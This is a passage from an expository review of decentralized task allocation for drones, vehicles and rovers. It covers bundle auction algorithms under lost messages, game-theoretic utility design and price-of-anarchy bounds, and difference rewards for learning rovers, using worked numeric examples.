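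Drones can also bid on groups of tasks. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes robots that claim clusters of nearby tasks or contest clusters that other robots hold. A drone that considered the tasks at 8 and 9 km as a pair would immediately calculate that they are worth 11 together.

Even with these remedies, the bidding can take a lot of computation. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), satellites use warped bids because a scheduling program computes each score, and its results do not always show diminishing returns. Bidding until the stopping condition was met took so much computing time that the satellites could not have scheduled their observations in time.

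### Tasks that depend on each other

Some tasks are worth nothing unless another task is also done, like the rescue that needed both a drone and a ground vehicle. The original bundle algorithm cannot account for these dependencies, so Whitten and colleagues added rules about when a drone may bid.

If one task depends on another but not the reverse, the drones use pessimistic bidding. For example, if a close-up inspection is useful only after the area has been mapped, a drone may bid for the inspection only once a drone has won the mapping task.

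Pessimistic bidding fails when two tasks depend on each other, such as two measurements from different positions that together locate a radio beacon, because each drone would wait for the other to bid first. For these tasks, a drone bids optimistically by claiming one measurement while the other is still free and counting the rounds that pass. If nobody claims the other measurement before a time limit, the drone gives up its claim and uses up one of a fixed number of attempts. When it has no attempts left, it must wait until the other measurement has a winner before bidding again.

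Some tasks exclude each other, such as photographing a field and scanning it with a laser for the same map. To take one of these tasks, a drone must outbid the winner of every task that its choice would rule out. When tasks must happen together or in a certain order, the drones also share their planned arrival times.

In simulated missions this version did better than the original, especially when there were many tasks. But the designer has more settings to get right. Short time limits make drones less likely to attempt paired tasks, while long ones delay agreement.

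### Tasks that arrive mid-mission

The guarantee assumes a fixed list of tasks. Buckman and colleagues compare three ways to handle a new task. The drones can keep every task they have won and bid only for the new one, give up all their tasks and start again, or give up only the tasks they bid lowest on.

Suppose the two survey drones have settled on their plan worth 19 when task D appears, worth 10 to drone 1 and 3 to drone 2. As before, a drone's second task is worth 2 less.

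| What each drone gives up | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B | C, D | 20 |
| Its lowest bid | A, D | C | 22 |
| Everything | D, B | A, C | 26 |

If the drones keep all their tasks, drone 1 has no room for D, so D goes to the drone that is worse at it. If each drone gives up one task, drone 1 can swap B for D, but then no drone does B. Only a full restart moves A to drone 2 and reaches the best possible total.

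In a swarm with 40 tasks and a network diameter of 5, a full restart could need on the order of 200 rounds of messages, against about 5 if the drones bid only for the new task. If the drones had already agreed on a plan and released the ten tasks with the lowest bids in the whole swarm, replanning would take about 50 rounds. They have to release the lowest bids because otherwise the bids in a bundle could rise and the drones might never agree. A team can choose how many tasks to release according to how valuable the new task is and how soon another is likely to arrive.

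### Lost messages and larger fleets

The original papers showed that the algorithm still works when the network changes, as long as information eventually gets through. Recent simulations test how it performs when much of that information never arrives.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares methods for dividing ten targets among four robots on a grid. It uses an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, in which robots do not need to bid at the same time. In one test, the robots stood still and had up to 500 rounds to agree on a plan. A plan was complete if every target appeared exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. Results are counts out of 100 trials.

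| Method | Complete, no messages lost | Stable, no messages lost | Complete, half lost | Stable, half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle algorithm | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance impact: robots compare how much each target adds to their routes | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Genetic search: robots evolve and exchange plans for the whole team | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Hybrid consensus: robots predict their teammates' plans, then compare | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
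| Clone matching: each robot solves the whole assignment itself | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The bundle algorithm did badly because a lost message can leave a target with two robots recorded as its winner, or none. Its bids were also based on travel distance, which does not guarantee diminishing returns. That may be why two trials failed to settle even when every message arrived.

Clone matching resembles Starling's method, but its perfect score should be interpreted with care. Every robot in the test had all the targets and starting positions from the beginning and needed no messages, so losing half the messages couldn't hurt its score.

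Failing to agree beforehand also matters less if the robots can correct mistakes as they go. Lott and Honary simulated moving robots under 24 kinds of poor communication. With the bundle algorithm, the longest route any robot took averaged 26.9 steps, only 10 percent more than the best method's 24.5. The gap in total travel was larger, 95.7 steps against the best method's 67.0, partly because robots visited targets that others had already reached.

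The right settings also depend on how reliable the network is. A companion study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), varied how many tasks a robot could hold in its bundle. When every message arrived, raising the limit from 1 to 12 cut total travel by 19 percent, because robots could plan efficient routes through neighbouring targets. But it made the longest route 46 percent longer, because fewer robots did more of the work. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the best limit for total travel fell to 2, and robots with a limit of 12 travelled 14 percent farther in total. Longer bundles probably leave more outdated claims in place when messages are lost.

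A short bundle is therefore better for finishing the survey quickly, while a long one is better for saving fuel if the radios are reliable. Bundle length affects this tradeoff even though it isn't in the scoring formula.

Larger fleets require more messages and more calculation. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) reports a version that cut communication by 52 percent with similar results. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes another variant, which divides the swarm into geographical clusters and solves a smaller problem in each.

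Planning everything in advance takes a lot of computing when there are many tasks. In Lott and Honary's tests with 50 targets, stationary robots and perfect communication, the bundle algorithm needed a median of 310 seconds of computing, compared with 0.15 seconds for clone matching. When the robots were moving and planned only two targets ahead, the bundle algorithm was faster, using 0.26 seconds over a whole mission compared with 0.96 for clone matching. These times come from Python programs on a laptop, so they are more useful for comparing the two methods than for estimating computing time on a real drone.

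Sometimes a swarm is too scattered for messages to reach every drone. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated 6 to 16 drones delivering supplies across a field 10 kilometres wide, with a radio range of only 250 metres. A typical mission with ten drones had about 15 contacts between pairs, with a median length of 12 seconds. When the drones ran the bundle algorithm once before leaving and kept to the result, they reached roughly 60 percent of the feasible tasks by their deadlines. Letting them bid again in flight, whenever they met another drone or finished a task, added about 10 percentage points.

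Liu and Zhang's own method raised the rate to about 80 percent. It builds on performance impact, prevents a drone from losing a task it has almost reached, and flags neglected tasks as their deadlines approach. They also ran it with 128 drones and 384 tasks, but did not test the bundle algorithm at that scale.

By design, each drone's unit utility differs from the system objective. A drone multiplies the cost of a task by a factor that grows with the task's distance from the drone's starting point. At the default setting, this doubles the cost of a task one-tenth of the map's diagonal away. Drones therefore tend to stay in their own areas and are less likely to head for the same distant task while out of contact. Without this penalty, the completion rate stayed at about 80 percent, but wasted flying rose from about 43 to 48 kilometres.

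## Vehicles that each follow their own utility: guarantees from game theory

In an auction, drones have to agree on a winner for every task. A swarm can also divide up tasks without an auction, and without any vehicle holding a plan for the whole swarm. Each vehicle looks at which sites it can reach and which vehicles are already there, then moves to the site with the highest unit utility. The others reconsider in turn until no vehicle gains by moving.

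Arslan, Marden and Shamma introduced this model in *Autonomous Vehicle-Target Assignment* (2007). They treated the vehicles as players in a game, self-interested only in the sense that each maximises the function its designer gave it. The designer has to choose unit utilities that each vehicle can calculate locally and that also serve the system objective, and then a procedure by which the vehicles settle on their choices. Marden and Wierman applied the same mathematics to sensing in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* (2008), where they spread sensors over the sectors of a map to maximise the probability of detecting an event.

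### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The vehicles stop changing their choices when they reach a pure Nash equilibrium, a joint choice from which no vehicle can raise its own utility by changing only its own choice. A problem can have several equilibria of very different quality, and it is hard to predict which one the vehicles will reach. The survey drones in the first example could end at a total of 22 or get stuck at 17, depending on which drone moved first.

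Researchers therefore judge a design by its worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the value of the system objective at that equilibrium divided by the best possible value. Despite the name, higher is better, and 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is optimal. For the survey drones it is at most 17/22, or about 0.77.

The price of anarchy is most useful when it covers a whole class of problems, because a designer usually has to write the vehicles' software before knowing how many vehicles will fly, where the sites will be or which vehicles can reach them. If the price of anarchy is 1/2 over all these possibilities, then in each case every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible total.

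### Equal share and marginal contribution

Suppose site A is worth 10, site B is worth 4, and one visit collects a site's full value. Vehicle 1 can reach both sites, but vehicle 2 can reach only A.

An equal-share utility divides a site's value equally among the vehicles there, while a marginal-contribution utility gives each vehicle only what it adds to the system objective.

| Vehicle 1's choice | Its equal share | Its marginal contribution | System total |
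|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, with vehicle 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Site B, alone | 4 | 4 | 14 |

With equal share, vehicle 1 stays at A because half of 10 is more than 4, and the swarm gets 10. With marginal contribution, it goes to B and the swarm gets 14.

Equal share still has advantages. A vehicle needs to know only what the site yields and how many vehicles are there, and the unit utilities always add up to the system total. To calculate its marginal contribution, a vehicle must also work out what the site would yield without it. That is easy if one visit collects everything, but takes slightly more work if sensors can miss things. Two sensors that each have a 60 percent chance of detecting an event have an 84 percent chance together. At a site worth 10, their expected yield is 8.4, so each equal share is 4.2, while each sensor's marginal contribution is 8.4 − 6 = 2.4.

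Equal share can also leave no equilibrium when the vehicles differ. In an example from Marden and Wierman, site 1 yields 6 with vehicle 1 alone, 4 with vehicle 2 alone and 6 with both, while site 2 yields 5, 1 and 10 in the same cases. If both vehicles start at site 1, each gets 3. Vehicle 1 moves to site 2, where it gets 5. Vehicle 2 follows, because half of 10 is more than the 4 it gets alone at site 1. Vehicle 1 then returns to site 1, where it gets 6 alone. Vehicle 2, left with 1, also returns to get 3, and the cycle repeats. Identical vehicles cannot cycle this way if they move one at a time.

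### Why the vehicles stop moving

Marginal contribution always has an equilibrium, even when the vehicles differ. Vehicle i's utility is

Uᵢ = W(all vehicles) − W(all vehicles except i),

where W is the system objective. The last term is the same wherever vehicle i goes. If a move raises the vehicle's own utility by 4, it therefore raises the system objective by exactly 4. A function that changes in step with every vehicle's utility like this is a potential function, and a game that has one is a potential game.

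Each improving move raises the system objective, so the vehicles can never return to an earlier joint choice. Since there are finitely many joint choices, they must eventually stop changing them. The best plan is also an equilibrium because no move can improve on it, but the vehicles may stop at a worse equilibrium before reaching it.

Identical vehicles with equal-share utilities also have a potential function, but it differs from the system objective. Each site with k vehicles contributes its value times 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. In the example with sites A and B, the potential is 10 + 5 = 15 when both vehicles are at A and 10 + 4 = 14 when they split up. If the vehicles start apart, vehicle 1 moves to A, which raises the potential from 14 to 15 but lowers the system total from 14 to 10.

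The argument requires vehicles to move one at a time. Suppose both vehicles could reach either site and both were at A. Each would calculate that it adds nothing at A but would add 4 at B, so both would leave for B. There, each would calculate that it could add 10 at A, so both would go back. Designers can prevent this cycle by making the vehicles take turns or by adding inertia, so that a vehicle sometimes stays where it is even when another site looks better.

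Agents that each follow their own utility can reach an equilibrium quickly. In the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) simulated 100 network nodes that each chose up to five of 1,000 data items to store. Every node reconsidered its choice once per round. Over 100,000 random cases, the nodes took between five and six rounds to settle on average, and never more than 11. Finding an equilibrium can take impractically long in the hardest problems of this type, but not when each vehicle chooses a single site.

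### How marginal contribution can lose half

Sites A and B are worth 1 each, and site C is worth 0. Vehicle 1 can reach A or B, and vehicle 2 can reach A or C. If vehicle 1 is at A and vehicle 2 is at C, the total value is 1. Neither vehicle has a reason to move, because vehicle 1 would add the same value at B as at A, and vehicle 2 would add nothing at A while vehicle 1 covers it. This is an equilibrium, but sending vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 2 to A would give a total of 2.

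When each vehicle's utility is its marginal contribution, any equilibrium in problems of this kind achieves at least half the value of the best plan. The best plan may cover some sites that the equilibrium leaves empty. It assigns a different vehicle to each of them, and that vehicle could move there and add the site's full value. Since it stays where it is, it must already contribute at least that much. The vehicles' contributions add up to no more than the equilibrium's total value, so the empty sites together are worth no more than that total. The best plan's other sites are already covered, so they too are worth no more than that total, and the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

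Marden and Wierman show that if the system objective has diminishing returns, the one-half guarantee holds for marginal contribution and, when the vehicles are identical, for equal share. The bidding drones' auction guarantees the same fraction, but here the guarantee applies to any equilibrium, however the vehicles reached it.

Travel costs can break the one-half guarantee, even though the vehicles still settle. Suppose A and B are worth 10 each, vehicle 1 has a travel cost of 9 to reach either one, and vehicle 2 can reach only A, at no cost. If vehicle 1 goes to A first, the total is 1. Vehicle 1 gains nothing by switching to B, and vehicle 2 adds nothing by joining it at A. The best plan sends vehicle 1 to B and vehicle 2 to A for a total of 11, so the vehicles have settled at about 9 percent of the best total. The guarantee assumes that sending another vehicle never lowers the total,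 so a designer who subtracts energy or time from the objective cannot rely on it.

### A better guarantee from a different utility

It would seem natural that vehicles do best when their utilities match the system objective as closely as possible. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, found that this is wrong for the worst case. When one visit collects a site's full value, the utility with the best guarantee gives each of j vehicles at a site this fraction of the value:

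f(j) = (j − 1)! / (e − 1) × (e − 1/0! − 1/1! − ... − 1/(j − 1)!)

e is Euler's number, about 2.718, and j! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j, with 0! equal to 1. The fractions lie between those of the other two utilities.

| Vehicles at the site | Equal share | Best for the worst case | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.254 | 0 |
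| 4 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0 |

This utility raises the price of anarchy from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The example with sites A, B and C shows how rewarding a vehicle for duplicating another's work can help. Vehicle 2 now gets 0.418 for joining vehicle 1 at A and 0 for going to C, so it goes to A. This lowers vehicle 1's utility at A to 0.418, so vehicle 1 moves to B, where it gets 1, and the swarm reaches the best total.

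The same reward lowers the total in the example with sites worth 10 and 4. Vehicle 1 gets 4.18 for sharing A, slightly more than the 4 it would get at B, so it stays at A and the total is 10 instead of 14. This happens more often with equal share, which gives a larger reward at a crowded site, and never happens with marginal contribution. The best utility for the worst case allows some losses of each kind so that neither can become too large.

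Finding this utility means checking it against infinitely many possible maps. Paccagnan and colleagues reduced this to a problem that a computer can solve quickly. For each vehicle, only its choices in the worst equilibrium and the best plan matter. For each site, the method counts the vehicles that go there only in the equilibrium, only in the best plan, or in both. A map can then be described by the total value of the sites with each combination of counts, and a linear programme can find the worst one. Another linear programme chooses the utility whose worst-case result is best. The designer needs to know only how a site's value depends on the number of vehicles there.

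Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, extended the result to any site whose value rises with diminishing returns. They split the value curve into simpler curves that each have a known best utility, then add those utilities together with the same weights. The resulting guarantee is

price of anarchy = 1 − c/e.

The letter c stands for curvature, which measures how far the value of an extra vehicle falls between the first vehicle at a site and the last. If V(k) is the site's value with k vehicles and the swarm has n vehicles, then

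c = 1 − [V(n) − V(n − 1)] / V(1).

Every equilibrium is optimal when the last vehicle adds as much as the first (c = 0), and the guarantee falls to 63 percent when the last vehicle adds nothing (c = 1). If three sensors each have a 50 percent chance of detecting an event, the first adds 0.5 to the chance of detection and the third adds 0.125, so c is 0.75 and the guarantee is 72 percent. With ten such sensors, the last adds about 0.001, and the guarantee falls to 63 percent.

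For sites where one visit is enough, even a central planner could not use a fast algorithm to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible total unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions. Letting the vehicles choose for themselves therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it does require every vehicle to know what the others are doing.

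### When vehicles cannot see or hear one another

A vehicle that receives no information about the others has to choose as if it were alone, so it goes to the most valuable site within reach, even if others are going there too. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (2017) gives a short argument for the worst case when no vehicle has information about any other. Each vehicle's site is worth at least as much as the one it would visit in the best plan. The swarm's total is at least the value of the best single site it visits, so with n vehicles it is at least 1/n of the best possible total. It can be as low as 1/n, because all n vehicles may choose the same site.

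Most failures are partial. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, distinguish blind vehicles, which cannot observe the others but remain visible to them, from isolated vehicles, which can neither observe nor be observed. For sites that need one visit, they prove that a single missing link anywhere in the swarm lowers the best possible guarantee from 0.63 to at most 1/2, whatever unit utilities the designer chooses. The guarantee then falls as more vehicles lose contact. These are the figures for marginal contribution in a swarm of ten:

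| Vehicles without contact | All blind | All isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

If at least one vehicle is blind, no other utility has a better guarantee than marginal contribution. A vehicle that can transmit but not receive does less damage than one that can do neither, because the others can still work around it. Crowding matters less when a second vehicle at a site still adds a lot of value. In one set of calculations, a site's value grew with the number of vehicles raised to the power 0.75, and the guarantee stayed above one-half even when every vehicle was blind.

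Which links are missing matters more than how many. Singh and Brown show that marginal contribution keeps its guarantee of 1/2 as long as at least one vehicle in every pair can observe the other. Ten vehicles in a fixed order meet this condition if each observes all those ahead of it, which takes 45 of the 90 possible one-way links.

This guarantee applies only if the vehicles settle, and on some networks they never do. Suppose three vehicles can each visit site A, worth 2, or site B, worth 1. Vehicle 1 sees only vehicle 2, vehicle 2 sees only vehicle 3, and vehicle 3 sees only vehicle 1, so in every pair one vehicle sees the other. Each vehicle does best at the site where the vehicle it sees is not, but with only two sites, all three cannot manage this at once. If they move one at a time from a plan that covers both sites, they keep both covered but switch between them forever. Singh and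 Brown leave such cases out of the calculation, so the price of anarchy does not reflect them.

If the map is known, the swarm may need very few communication links. Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, start with an equilibrium that the vehicles could reach with full communication, in which each vehicle would do worse by moving. A vehicle needs to hear from another only if the other covers a site that the first could reach and would prefer to its own. If site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4, vehicle 1 at B has to know that vehicle 2 is at A, but vehicle 2 does not need to know anything about vehicle 1. With only these links, the chosen equilibrium is the only one. If any link fails, the chosen allocation is no longer an equilibrium.

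This is consistent with the finding that one missing link lowers the guarantee, because Singh and Brown consider the worst map that could arise after the link fails, whereas Collins and colleagues choose the links to suit one map. Collins and colleagues also assume that the vehicles could all visit different sites and that no vehicle has two options of equal value. An operator could use their method to decide which links to repair first after a disaster, but the list would have to change whenever the sites did.

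For tasks that need teams, where each extra vehicle at a site adds at least as much value as the one before, Singh and Brown prove that the best guarantee comes from vehicles that ignore each other, even when their radios work perfectly. Losing communication therefore does not lower the guarantee. But even this best guarantee can be very low. If a site's value grows with the square of the number of vehicles there, the guarantee for n vehicles is 1/n, or 10 percent for ten vehicles.

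### What a worst-case bound tells an operator

An operator can use these bounds to compare designs before knowing where a swarm will work, but not to predict its typical performance. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 random problems with 10 vehicles and 11 sites. Each vehicle chose between two random sites and had an 80 percent chance of success at either. For each problem, the researchers compared the worst equilibrium with the best plan.

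| Unit utility | Guaranteed share of the best total | Lowest share in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Best for the worst case | 0.688 | 0.802 |

Results can also be well above the guarantee in larger swarms. Marden and Wierman simulated 100 sensors spread over 25 sectors with equal-share utilities. The sensors settled at a total of 11.46, which is 89 percent of the best possible total of 12.81, although the text of the paper gives 93.6 percent.

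The utility with the best guarantee may not have the best typical result. Chandan and colleagues simulated ten vehicles settling on a choice in 1,000 random problems at each of three success rates. When every vehicle used the system objective as its utility, the worst result was lower than with the other utilities tested, but the median was higher. A vehicle ranks its options in the same order whether it uses the system objective or its marginal contribution. An operator who runs a survey every day and can make up for a bad day would probably prefer the higher median, while the better guarantee may matter more for a search that happens only once.

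The worst cases also depend on coincidental ties between options. In the example that loses exactly half, vehicle 1 is indifferent between A and B, and vehicle 2 between A and C. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) proves that such ties are necessary in a related class of games, where players share resources such as roads. If one of these games reaches the worst-case bound, every player could switch to its part in the best plan without doing worse. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) studies a standard worst-case example with three players and finds that learning rules that gradually adjust choices move away from the bad equilibrium.

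This is only partly reassuring, because the outcome can be almost as bad without any ties. If A is worth 1.01 and C is worth 0.01, both vehicles strictly prefer to stay where they are, and small changes in the values don't alter that. Together they get 1.02, or 51 percent of the possible 2.01.

The same caution applies when vehicles lose contact. Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, prove that a swarm with a very poor guarantee is always close to one in which the best plan is an equilibrium. They measure closeness by D, the total value one would have to add to the sites to make the best plan an equilibrium, with the most valuable site worth 1. If k vehicles cannot observe the others, the price of anarchy is at least the lower of 1/2 and 1/(1 + k − D).

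Suppose ten vehicles without contact can each visit a shared site worth 1 or a private site worth 0.9, and an eleventh vehicle can reach only the shared site. All eleven go to the shared site and collect a total of 1. If the ten had gone to their private sites, the total would have been 10. Adding just over 0.1 to the value of each private site would make the ten vehicles choose them, so the case is fragile in Seaton and Brown's sense. But a 10 percent difference between sites is not rare, and an operator cannot make a private site more informative than it is.

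The operator can change how the vehicles choose. Seaton and Brown simulated a similar case in which vehicles usually picked the site that looked best but sometimes picked another at random. With almost no randomness, the swarm averaged 9 percent of the best total. With a moderate amount, it averaged 46 percent, because some vehicles went to sites that were nearly as good and otherwise empty. Adding more randomness lowered the total again because it sent vehicles to worthless sites.

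Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) show in *When Smoothness is Not Enough* that their bounds also cover broader kinds of equilibrium, in which vehicles choose at random or coordinate through shared signals. The bounds therefore apply to the average results of many learning rules under which vehicles keep changing their choices and never settle on one plan.

Like the auction's guarantee, all these percentages refer only to the total as the system objective scores it.

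## Rovers that learn from their own contribution

The vehicles in the previous section could calculate what they would add at each site before they moved. A rover that steers by rough sensor readings often has to learn by trial instead. It tries a way of driving, receives a reward and keeps what worked. Because the rover learns from its unit utility, that utility must both rank the options correctly and let the rover work out which of its own actions helped.

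In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer (2004) tested rewards on a simulated group of planetary rovers. Researchers were still using versions of their rover problem in 2026.

### The rover problem

The rovers drive around a flat area containing points of interest, or sites, each with its own value. An observation is worth the site's value divided by the square of the rover's distance from it. A minimum distance keeps the result from becoming infinite when a rover is on top of a site. Only the closest rover's observation counts, so the system objective at each moment is

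G = Σⱼ Vⱼ / (squared distance from site j to the nearest rover),

where Vⱼ is the value of site j. The group's score for a trial is the sum of G over all its time steps.

A rover divides its surroundings into four quarters and gets two readings from each, one for nearby sites and one for nearby rovers. A small neural network turns the eight readings into a movement. Each rover keeps ten versions of its network. At the start of a trial it picks one, usually the best so far, makes random changes to it and drives with it for 15 time steps. It then scores the new version, adds it to the collection and deletes the worst version.

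The reward is the rule for scoring a version. Agogino and Tumer compared three rewards. The first is a local reward, which is what the rover would collect if it were alone, the second is the group score G, and the third is based on the rover's contribution.

### Aligned and learnable rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, set two requirements for a unit's reward. It must be aligned with the system objective, meaning that when only one unit changes its behaviour, its reward rises or falls with the objective. It must also be learnable, meaning that it responds strongly to the unit's own actions and weakly to those of other units.

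They illustrate the difference with stock options, which align employees with the company's success. But in a large company one person's work barely affects the share price, so an employee can learn little from watching the price.

Suppose rovers 1 and 2 are at distances of 2 and 4 from site A, which has a value of 80, and rover 3 is at a distance of 3 from site B, which has a value of 72. The sites are so far apart that a rover near one collects practically nothing from the other. The group collects 80/2² = 20 from A and 72/3² = 8 from B, for a total of 28.

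| | Local reward | Group score | Total without this rover | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1, at A | 20 | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| Rover 2, at A | 5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Rover 3, at B | 8 | 28 | 20 | 8 |

Rover 2 adds nothing at site A because rover 1 is closer. If it moved to a third site, C, which no rover is observing, it would collect 4 and raise the group's total from 28 to 32, but its local reward would fall from 5 to 4. The local reward is perfectly learnable, since no other rover affects it, but it is not aligned with the group's total, so rover 2 would learn to stay at A.

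The group score is aligned by definition, but it is hard to learn from. Suppose rover 2 tries C, and in the same trial rover 3 drifts to a distance of 6 from B, where it collects only 2. The total falls from 28 to 26. If rover 2 learns from the group score, it would count its move to C as a mistake, even though the move added 4. With 30 or 100 rovers all trying things at once, each rover's effect is even harder to pick out.

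Rover 2's contribution, on the other hand, rises from 0 to 4 whatever rover 3 does.

### The difference reward

The difference reward pays each unit its marginal contribution:

Dᵢ = G(all units) − G(all units except i).

The second term does not depend on what unit i does, so when only that unit changes its behaviour, its reward changes by exactly as much as the system objective. This is why the reward is aligned, and also why the vehicles in the previous section always had an equilibrium.

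The subtraction also makes the reward easier to learn from, because it removes what the group would have collected without that rover. Other units can still affect the reward, though. For example, if rover 1 leaves site A, rover 2's contribution there rises from 0 to 5.

Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Instead of removing the unit, a designer can replace its action with a fixed one. The reward stays aligned because the second term still does not depend on the unit's action, but the replacement affects how easily the unit learns. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations of people choosing which nights to visit a bar that is best when neither empty nor crowded, replacing a person's choice with an average one worked better than removing the person.

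Calculating the reward takes one extra evaluation of G per unit. *Shapley-style* methods, which divide credit by considering different subsets of the group, can need far more, since ten units have 1,024 subsets. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a paper outside robotics, uses the leave-one-out calculation because it needs fewer evaluations.

The same reward works for sequences of actions. *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, 2002) gives an example in which two agents stand on a row of six squares and each can make two moves. A token worth 10 lies two squares to the right of agent 1 and one square to the left of agent 2. Another, worth 5, lies two squares to the right of agent 2, where only agent 2 can reach it in time.

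If each agent's reward is what it collects, agent 2 takes the token worth 10 on its first move. Agent 1 arrives too late, and the total is 10. Under the difference reward, agent 2 also gets 10 for that move but loses 10 on the second, when agent 1 would have picked up the same token, so its reward for the whole sequence is 0. If agent 2 instead moves right to the smaller token, its reward is 5 and the total rises to 15.

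Tumer and colleagues had ten agents learn to collect tokens on a grid of 100 squares. Agents that learned from the value of the tokens they collected themselves did worse than agents that moved at random, because they competed for the most valuable tokens. Agents that learned from the difference reward performed almost optimally.

### The rover experiments

Agogino and Tumer's 2004 study had three scenarios. The first used ten rovers, and the sites stayed in the same places from trial to trial. In the second, a site lost value each time a rover observed it. The third had 30 rovers and 30 sites, and the sites moved to random positions before every trial, so the rovers had to learn a general way of driving instead of memorising a map.

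The difference reward gave the best results in all three scenarios. In the first, rovers with the local reward quickly learned to drive towards sites and then stopped improving. Rovers with the group score learned slowly but eventually overtook them. The group score did worse when the sites lost value, because more of the world changed at every step. The local reward was especially poor in the crowded third scenario, where it often led rovers to valuable sites that others were already observing.

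Agogino and Tumer report that the difference reward outperformed the group score by up to 600 percent. This percentage probably compares how much each reward improved on rovers that moved at random. It cannot mean that rovers collected seven times as much information in the third scenario, where the highest plotted total (about 1,450) is less than a third above the lowest (about 1,100).

Agogino and Tumer's next article, *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (2008), reports gains of up to 400 percent over the group score. A draft of the article adds that these gains are "over random rovers", so the percentage compares how much each method improves on random driving. Suppose random rovers collect a total of 1,000, rovers trained on the group score collect 1,050 and rovers trained on the difference reward collect 1,250. The second improvement (250) is 400 percent larger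 than the first (50), but the total is only 19 percent higher.

The later experiments were harder because nothing returned to its starting position between trials, and sites kept disappearing and appearing over 3,000 time steps. Agogino and Tumer varied the number of rovers from 5 to 70, the noise in their sensors and how far away they could detect one another.

The difference reward's advantage grew with the number of rovers. The local reward did as well as the group score with only five rovers, because they rarely met, but worse than random driving with many. Tumer and Agogino explain in *Evolving Multi Rover Systems in Dynamic and Noisy Environments* that rovers with the local reward crowded around a few sites, whereas random rovers at least spread out.

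Noise hurt the difference reward more than the other two, but the difference reward still performed far better than they did when the noise was 80 percent as large as the sensor signal. Noise slightly helped rovers using the local reward by keeping them from learning some counterproductive habits.

The communication tests were the most encouraging for real missions. In an area 75 units wide, each rover estimated its reward using only the rovers within a set radius. With a radius of 4 units, which covers about 1 percent of the area, rovers using the difference reward did almost as well as with full communication. Their performance did not drop until the radius was down to 2. Rovers using the group score needed a radius of more than 20 to beat those using the local reward.

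However, more communication did not always help, as the difference reward did worse at a radius of 10 units than at 5. Ignoring distant rovers makes the reward less aligned but easier to learn from, and at 10 units the loss of alignment outweighed the benefit.

### Estimating a contribution from a broadcast score

To calculate its exact difference reward, a rover needs the formula for G and the positions of any other rovers that affect its contribution. Colby, Curran and colleagues (2014), in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Knowledge*, tested a method that needs neither. Some central source broadcasts the value of G, and each rover trains a second neural network to predict that value from its own situation and movement. The rover then subtracts the network's prediction for a fixed default situation and movement:

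estimated Dᵢ = G − predicted G if rover i had been in its default state.

The prediction leaves out what the other rovers are doing at that moment, so it cannot remove their influence as precisely as the exact calculation does. It is also little more than noise early in training, but it becomes more useful as the other rovers' behavior becomes more regular.

Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) describe the same experiments more fully in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, with as many sites as rovers and 150 runs. They also tested alignment in a million random situations by moving one rover and checking whether its network's output had the same sign as the change in G.

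| | 10 rovers | 100 rovers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance relative to the exact difference reward | 88% | 79% |
| Improvement over the group score | 23% | 49% |
| Situations in which the prediction passed the alignment test | 94% | 78% |

These figures also imply that the exact difference reward beat the group score by about 40 percent with ten rovers, since the estimate reached 88 percent of the exact reward's performance and beat the group score by 23 percent. With 100 rovers, the same calculation gives about 89 percent.

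Colby and colleagues put the trained networks on five wheeled robots and used ten people to represent the sites. The robots fully observed nine of the people in the first trial. In the second, after the people had regrouped, they fully observed all ten; one robot got stuck, but the others compensated. The robots needed a central computer to work out their relative positions, because their laser scanners could not reliably detect the other robots. The two trials show that the learned driving works on real machines, but not that this reward produces better driving than another would, because no other reward was tested.

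### Sites that need several rovers at once

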